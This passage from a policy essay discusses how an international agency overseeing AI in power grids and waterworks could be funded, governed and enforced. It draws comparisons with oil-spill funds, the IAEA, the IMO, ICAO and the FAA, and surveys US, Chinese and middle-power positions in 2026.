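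A true levy is better used for compensation. Suppose that participating countries together generated 2,700 terawatt-hours a year, about as much as the European Union, and one faulty controller caused €1.6 billion of damage. If their utilities shared the whole bill after the accident, as oil receivers do, they would pay about 59 euro cents per megawatt-hour, or roughly €2 for a household that uses 3.5 megawatt-hours a year. Insurance would reduce the amount. Collecting the money afterwards also avoids holding a large reserve that a government might be tempted to take in a bad year. But victims would have to wait for payment unless the fund could borrow in the meantime.

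### When the industry pays its overseer

Many people object to industry funding because it can lead to capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. The risk is especially high when a company can choose who checks it, because an inspector known to be strict could lose customers to a more lenient one. The owner of the *Erika*, an oil tanker that sank off France in 1999, paid the Italian classification society RINA to certify the ship. French courts convicted RINA for its part in the resulting oil spill, and France's highest court upheld the conviction in 2012.

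The conditions attached to the money can matter as much as the money. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in return for faster decisions, and the agency renegotiates its review targets with them every five years. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have later safety problems than drugs approved at other times. The FDA disputed some of their data. An AI regulator should be careful about promising a developer a decision by a fixed date, especially when testers have found something they do not understand.

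Public funding doesn't prevent capture either. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, gets most of its money from taxes on tickets and fuel and from the general budget, and aircraft makers do not pay it for certificates. Yet a congressional committee concluded in 2020 that the FAA had let Boeing employees do too much of the checking of the 737 MAX. The FAA depended on Boeing for expertise, and an AI agency could easily end up in the same position because the people who understand a large model best usually work for its developer.

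Some safeguards against pressure from the companies that pay for oversight have a fairly good record. In the oil-spill funds, governments set the total, a published formula divides it among the companies that pay, and those companies have no vote. The US nuclear regulator recovers nearly all its costs from the plants and companies it licenses, but Congress decides how much it may spend, so a plant owner cannot bargain with inspectors over their budget. A company that wants an EU certificate for a large aircraft has to go to EASA, even if it would prefer another assessor. Companies can still lobby governments under these rules, but they cannot directly punish an inspector by paying less or going elsewhere.

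Limits on any one payer's share have worked less well. The United Nations caps the largest contribution to its regular budget at 22%, but unpaid dues still forced it to cut posts. The limit on Japan's contributions to the Supplementary Fund made joining more attractive, but companies in other countries had to cover the difference. A cap of perhaps 10% would reduce an AI agency's dependence on one developer or government if enough others joined to cover the rest.

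It is too early to judge the newer attempts to limit donors' influence. In 2022, members of the World Health Organization decided to raise their compulsory contributions in stages to half of its core budget, because donors were determining so much of its work. ICAO has created a Strategic Fund, for which it aims to raise CAD 10.5 million over three years. Donors to the fund do not choose the projects, but the money is limited to safety, security and other agreed priorities.

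An AI agency would also need a rule on non-cash gifts, because developers can give it things that are worth more than cash. An agency with $35 million a year would be tempted by free computing power, early access to a model and engineers on loan. It should publish the value of each gift and refuse any from a company whose system it is checking. If it needs a developer's engineers to explain a model, it can question them as witnesses rather than take them on loan.

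## Membership, voting and enforcement

Even an agency that refuses gifts from developers answers to its member governments, which approve its budget, choose its head and decide what to do when one of them breaks the rules. Most agencies leave much of this to a board of a few dozen states, because nearly 200 delegations could not supervise daily work. States with large industries expect seats on that board, and an agency would have little to oversee if those states did not join.

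### How the IAEA and the IMO fill their boards

The IAEA's Board of Governors has 35 members. Each year the outgoing board designates the ten states most advanced in nuclear technology, including the production of raw materials such as uranium. If any of eight world regions has no state among the ten, the board also designates the most advanced state in that region. In practice, this brings the number of designated members to thirteen. The General Conference, where every member state has a seat, elects the other 22 for two-year terms and spreads them across the regions.

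The leading nuclear states keep their seats year after year, but each has one vote and none has a veto. The budget needs a two-thirds majority. Most other decisions, including a finding that a state has broken its inspection agreement, need a simple majority.

The IMO's Council has 40 members. Ten are states with the largest interest in providing shipping services, and ten are other states with the largest interest in seaborne trade. The remaining 20 have some other special interest in shipping, and they ensure that every major region has a seat. The IMO's members elect the whole Council every two years, so a large fleet helps a state win a seat but doesn't guarantee one. Russia lost its place among the ten shipping states in December 2023.

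The Council supervises the IMO's budget and work. The Maritime Safety Committee writes the safety rules, and every member can attend it. States with large fleets have more influence there, because states with half the world's tonnage can block an amendment to SOLAS.

An agency for AI in infrastructure could borrow the IMO's distinction between states that supply a service and states that depend on it. Some seats would go to countries with many developers and others to countries whose grids, ports and waterworks rely heavily on AI. Regional seats would represent countries like C in the imagined blackout, which may use no AI but has a neighbour that does.

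### When most developers are in two countries

Nearly all the leading developers of frontier models are American or Chinese, but every country has power grids and waterworks. On a board like the IAEA's, the American and Chinese governments would have 2 of 35 votes. In practice they would have more influence than that, since either could tell its companies to withhold records.

A rule like the IMO's tonnage threshold would give states with large AI companies far more power. If states could block a new rule whenever their companies together earned at least half of all AI revenue, a country whose companies earned 60% (an invented figure) could veto any rule alone. If votes were instead allocated by electricity generation, China would have about a third and the United States about a seventh, just short of half together, but a small country with a vulnerable grid would have very little voting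 power.

The agency could instead require two majorities, one among all members and one among the ten or so states with the most developers, with each state having one vote. Two states could not block a decision by themselves, but they could still leave, and the agency would then have no way to question most frontier developers. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, accept some loss of fairness because powerful states may not take part at all without extra influence. They mention weighted votes, permanent seats and decision by consensus, which in practice also favours powerful states.

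Control software is less concentrated in the United States and China than frontier models are. K-water and Swissgrid developed their own systems, and much of the world's industrial control equipment comes from companies such as Siemens in Germany, Schneider Electric in France and Hitachi in Japan. A board whose membership reflected these manufacturers would be considerably more balanced than one based on frontier developers alone. The balance would shift towards the United States and China only if operators replaced specialised software with general-purpose models.

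Trager and colleagues also doubt that an AI agency should belong to the United Nations. The permanent members of the Security Council all wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which made the IAEA easier to run, but their interests in AI differ more. An independent non-profit could start without a treaty, as did ICANN, which manages the internet's domain names. It could also admit Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips but belongs to neither ICAO nor the IAEA. However, a private body would have to work hard to persuade governments that it had any right to judge their regulators.

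### Four ways to put pressure on a state

The mildest form of enforcement is publicity. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) puts countries with weak controls against money laundering on a "grey" or "black" list. Banks then treat customers there with more suspicion, so a listed country loses money as well as reputation. According to Trager and colleagues, 76% of countries complied with the FATF's recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012, although it is unclear whether money laundering fell. But attackers could use a public list of countries with badly supervised grid software to choose their targets.

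States can also stop recognising each other's certificates. The IMO cannot punish anyone, but foreign ports can detain or turn away ships from a country that falls below the IMO's main standards. This threat would not work on power plants, because they stay in one country.

Trade restrictions can affect even fixed infrastructure such as power plants, which need imported parts and software. Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 review of treaties by Steven Hoffman and others as evidence that a link to trade makes treaties more effective. The review offers only limited support for this, because its successful examples were mostly treaties about trade and finance themselves, and a safety treaty with a trade penalty attached may not work as well. However, the review did find that enforcement mechanisms could make treaties in other fields more effective.

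An agency can refer a state to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions that every UN member must apply. The Council would first have to find that the case threatens international peace, which a badly tested grid controller would be very unlikely to do. The United States and China could also veto any measure against themselves or their allies.

The US FAA's downgrade of India shows that losing access to a market can change a government's behaviour. The FAA rates whether other countries' aviation authorities meet ICAO's standards, and in January 2014 it lowered India's rating to Category 2. Indian airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add any, and American airlines could no longer sell seats on Indian flights under their own flight numbers. Shortly before the decision, India's government already knew of the FAA's findings and had approved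 75 more posts for full-time inspectors. The FAA restored the top rating in April 2015. An ICAO audit in 2012 had also criticised India's oversight, so the rating was not the only pressure. But the downgrade directly hurt airlines that could complain to their own government, and India could solve the problem mainly by hiring and training people.

Some governments would comply with international safety rules if they had help. After ICAO found a serious safety concern in a 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan, specialists from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained the country's staff on site, and Kyrgyzstan resolved the concern. Many small states that could not check AI in a waterworks could probably do so with similar help.

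Referral to the Security Council did not stop North Korea from developing nuclear weapons. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in December 2002 and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In February the IAEA's board referred the case to the Council with no votes against. The Council discussed it in April but took no action, partly because China opposed pressuring North Korea. The Council imposed sanctions after North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006, but North Korea carried out five more tests by 2017.

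The FAA had leverage over India because it could withhold the additional flights to the United States that India wanted. The Security Council had less leverage over North Korea, which wanted nuclear weapons more than anything the Council was able or willing to take away.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

The scheme of Trager and colleagues is the most developed proposal for enforcing AI rules through trade. Two of its twelve authors worked for Microsoft, which would be subject to the rules. It has four main steps:

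1. A group of states founds an International AI Organization (IAIO), which agrees minimum standards with national regulators.
2. The IAIO checks whether each state has put the standards into law and is able to enforce them. It then certifies the state, not the companies in it.
3. The state licenses its own companies. Trager and colleagues suggest licences for frontier models trained with more than, for example, 10²⁴ calculations, for the firms that train them, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 AI chips.
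4. Certified states refuse to import products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states. They can also refuse to sell those states AI chips.

The founders could also make the trade restrictions a condition of certification, so a state that kept trading with an uncertified country would lose its own certificate. Enforcement would then happen by default, whereas it usually fails because punishing a violator is expensive and damages relations, and each government hopes another will do it. Trager and colleagues admit that founding such a strict scheme would take more political will, and that other members might weaken or abandon it if a large market left.

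National regulators would inspect AI companies and the International AI Organization (IAIO) would examine only the regulators, so governments would not have to let foreign inspectors into their companies. A country without the expertise to inspect its own companies could invite the IAIO to do it, but would impose any penalty itself. Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few major states could start the scheme with only partial agreement on standards.

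The restrictions would also have to survive a challenge at the World Trade Organization. Its judges weigh how important the goal is, how much the measure contributes to it, how far it restricts trade, and whether a milder alternative is reasonably available. Trager and colleagues think well-designed controls would probably pass. The last test could be hard to meet for a grid controller, because a developer in an uncertified country could argue that B should test the controller itself instead of banning everything from that country.

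### A grid controller from an uncertified country

Trager and colleagues designed the scheme for frontier models but say states could apply it more broadly. For infrastructure, the licences in the third step would cover developers of control software. The International AI Organization (IAIO) would certify country A if A's regulator supervised its developers properly, and country B would let its grid company install software only from certified countries.

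The first difficulty is that the software does not pass through customs, because the grid company can download it, receive it as an update or let the developer run it from a server in A. B should therefore enforce the rule through the grid company's operating licence. The company is easy to locate, already has a regulator and has a great deal to lose, so this gap is easier to close than it would be for a chatbot with millions of anonymous users.

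Tracing where the software came from is harder. A company in certified country D might build the controller on an open model trained in uncertified country A and have a contractor in a third country retrain it. A pump containing a small AI model may pass through several factories before a waterworks buys it. Country B may have few suppliers left if it bans all such products, but if it checks only the final seller, a developer in A can open an office in D and sell from there.

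A certificate from the developer's country also misses much of the risk. That country's regulator can check how the developer selected its data and tested its model, but the relays, meters and staff are in the importing country. A good controller from a certified country can still cause a blackout if engineers in the importing country set the limits badly. An import rule would not affect software that an operator writes for itself, like Swissgrid's, because that software never crosses a border.

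The scheme does least for C, which suffered the blackout. A rule that protects B from A's software does not protect C from B's grid, because C imported electricity rather than the controller. If C refuses electricity from B, it may have to burn more expensive fuel or cut off its own customers. C's practical remedy is to limit how much power B may send across the shared lines until the IAIO has certified B's regulator. This requires neither an import ban nor a finding that A was at fault.

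Withdrawing A's certificate after B had installed the controller would create another problem, because a strict ban would stop the next update, which might repair a dangerous fault. Members would need to exempt safety repairs and give operators enough time to move to another system.

Some of these faults can be fixed, but the scheme also needs large markets to join, and the largest has said it will not join.

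### The American and Chinese positions

The United States government has rejected global AI governance several times in 2026. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that in June, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg argued that governments should treat AI mainly as an opportunity rather than something to restrict. On 22 September, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and that he would not stifle a technology he described as bigger than the industrial revolution. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) adds that the Department of Justice would monitor the technology instead. Trump repeated his refusal at a meeting of Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November. Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* reports that he has also warned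 that far-reaching international rules could hold America back in its race with China.

The United States has also resisted much weaker arrangements. France proposed a G7 working group to test advanced models and exchange information about incidents. The United States declined to join the other six members in a joint statement and asked them to wait for the results of its own assessment, according to UA.News' *USA odrzuciły francuską inicjatywę G7 ws. bezpieczeństwa AI*, which relays a report by Politico Europe. A White House official called the plan vague and worried about needless bureaucracy. France intended to try again in December.

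The refusal is partial. In September, Trump and President Xi agreed to create a channel for urgent messages about AI incidents. On 10 November, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that the two governments had held technical talks on AI safeguards but had nothing to announce (IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*). The United States also uses the FAA's ratings to make other countries follow a UN agency's standards. It seems to object mainly to rules that others could impose on American companies.

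The argument that oversight would slow AI development in the race with China is weak when applied to a grid controller, because a requirement to test relays or tell a neighbour about a fault would not delay frontier models. The complaint about bureaucracy deserves more attention, since an AI agency could easily repeat work that aviation and nuclear regulators already do.

China has supported an international institution since at least October 2023, when it called in its Global AI Governance Initiative for discussions within the United Nations on creating one. In the same document, China insists on respect for national sovereignty and opposes exclusive groups of countries. Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 to found the World AI Cooperation Organization, headquartered in that city. A report by the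 Chinese state news agency Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), lists aims such as making AI beneficial, safe and fair, but mentions no inspections or penalties.

The next day Xi called for keeping AI under human control. He also opposed stretching the idea of national security in AI, or placing one country's security above that of others, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). The United States was limiting chip exports at the time. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that, according to the Chinese account of Xi's meeting with Trump on 19 November, both sides promised to cooperate more on AI. Washington had not yet published its own account.

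The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) fairly describes China as not opposed to oversight within the UN, but nothing in these statements suggests that China would let foreign inspectors into its control rooms. China may get more influence from technical standards. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, reports that a Chinese state-backed academy leads an effort to build a testing system around an ITU standard for AI models. If regulators elsewhere adopt such tests, China will have helped, without any treaty, to define what counts as safe.

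At the same meetings in Geneva in July, the ITU's deputy head, Tomas Lamanauskas, said that binding global rules were essentially unachievable in the current political climate. A former Kenyan adviser interviewed in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) said that the UN's existing AI panel and dialogue could gain stronger roles only when members review them in 2027 or 2028.

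### Middle powers and access to their markets

Countries with few leading developers still buy a lot of AI. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose that states such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the members of the EU use this buying power together. A developer could sell in their combined market only if it accepted testing before deployment and independent audits, according to the summary in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). LaForge and Orr want the group to prepare a common plan for the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027. The idea has political support, but there is no treaty yet. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said on 18 November that it was "past time" for international frameworks, and more than 30 leaders have backed an appeal that Norway and Finland launched.

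A hypothetical example shows why the countries need to act together. If a developer earned a profit of $4 million a year from grid controllers in one country, and that country required tests costing $10 million a year, the developer would leave the market. If ten similar countries accepted the same tests, refusing them would put $40 million a year in profit at risk, so the developer would probably agree to pay the $10 million. If each country insisted on its own tests, the cost could rise to $100 million a year and the developer would leave all ten.

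In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht considers this kind of leverage over American and Chinese developers unrealistic, and thinks safety advocates in middle powers should concentrate on making the use of AI go well at home. Developer countries can also apply pressure in return. Brookings, an American think tank, notes that Washington can restrict access to models, withdraw licences for chips, and control some equipment made abroad with American technology. An essay from the Geneva Graduate Institute describes how Pax Silica, a US-led alliance on chips, computing power and minerals, admits countries according to their political alignment. Japan and South Korea are members, so joining a group that restricted American AI would be risky for them.

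These objections are strong for frontier models, which a country may be unable to replace, but weaker for infrastructure. A water company that rejects an untested foreign controller can keep its conventional equipment, buy from a European or Japanese manufacturer, or develop its own software as K-water did. Its regulator already decides what it may install. Market conditions for grid and water software would also fit Leicht's recommendation to make the use of AI go well at home.

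### Letting foreign inspectors into a power plant

Governments have good reasons to refuse foreign inspection of their grids and plants. An enemy that can cut off electricity can stop hospitals, factories and military bases at once, and an inspector will still know what he saw if his country later becomes hostile, whatever confidentiality rules apply. International inspectors are also not accountable to a country's voters, who can remove a minister for neglecting the grid.

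States have accepted limited inspection of some very sensitive sites, usually because they got something in return. Most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty let the IAEA inspect their nuclear material. In exchange, the treaty promises them access to peaceful nuclear technology, and each gets some assurance that its neighbours are not building a bomb. Most suppliers also will not sell them reactors without full inspections. The bargain is unequal because the treaty does not require the five states it recognises as nuclear powers, including the United States and China, to accept these inspections, though all five let the IAEA into some civilian plants. Countries that use AI in their power grids might reasonably object to a similar exemption for the countries that develop it.

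The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer precedent for private industry. Its 193 member countries allow international inspectors into commercial chemical plants, many of which have trade secrets. In return, their companies can trade certain chemicals that members may not sell to non-members.

After Chernobyl, nuclear power companies founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which inspects plants without a treaty between governments. About every four years, a team of engineers from other companies, often from other countries, spends a few weeks examining each working plant. The association gives the plant expert advice and keeps the report confidential. Confidentiality makes managers more willing to show weaknesses, but the public has to trust that the plant acts on the advice. Grid operators could set up similar reviews of AI controllers fairly quickly, perhaps starting with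 neighbours that already share outage plans.

A country that accepts an inspection could in return receive warnings about faults in the same software elsewhere, and cover from a compensation fund. The most valuable reward for B might be permission to export more power. Suppose C allows B's controller to shift only 200 megawatts across the border, but would allow 500 if a joint team tested the device that enforces the limit. If B used the extra 300 megawatts for half the hours in a year and made a profit of €10 per megawatt-hour, it would earn about €13 million. A country without cross-border power lines would gain much less from an inspection, but its neighbours would also have less reason to ask for one.
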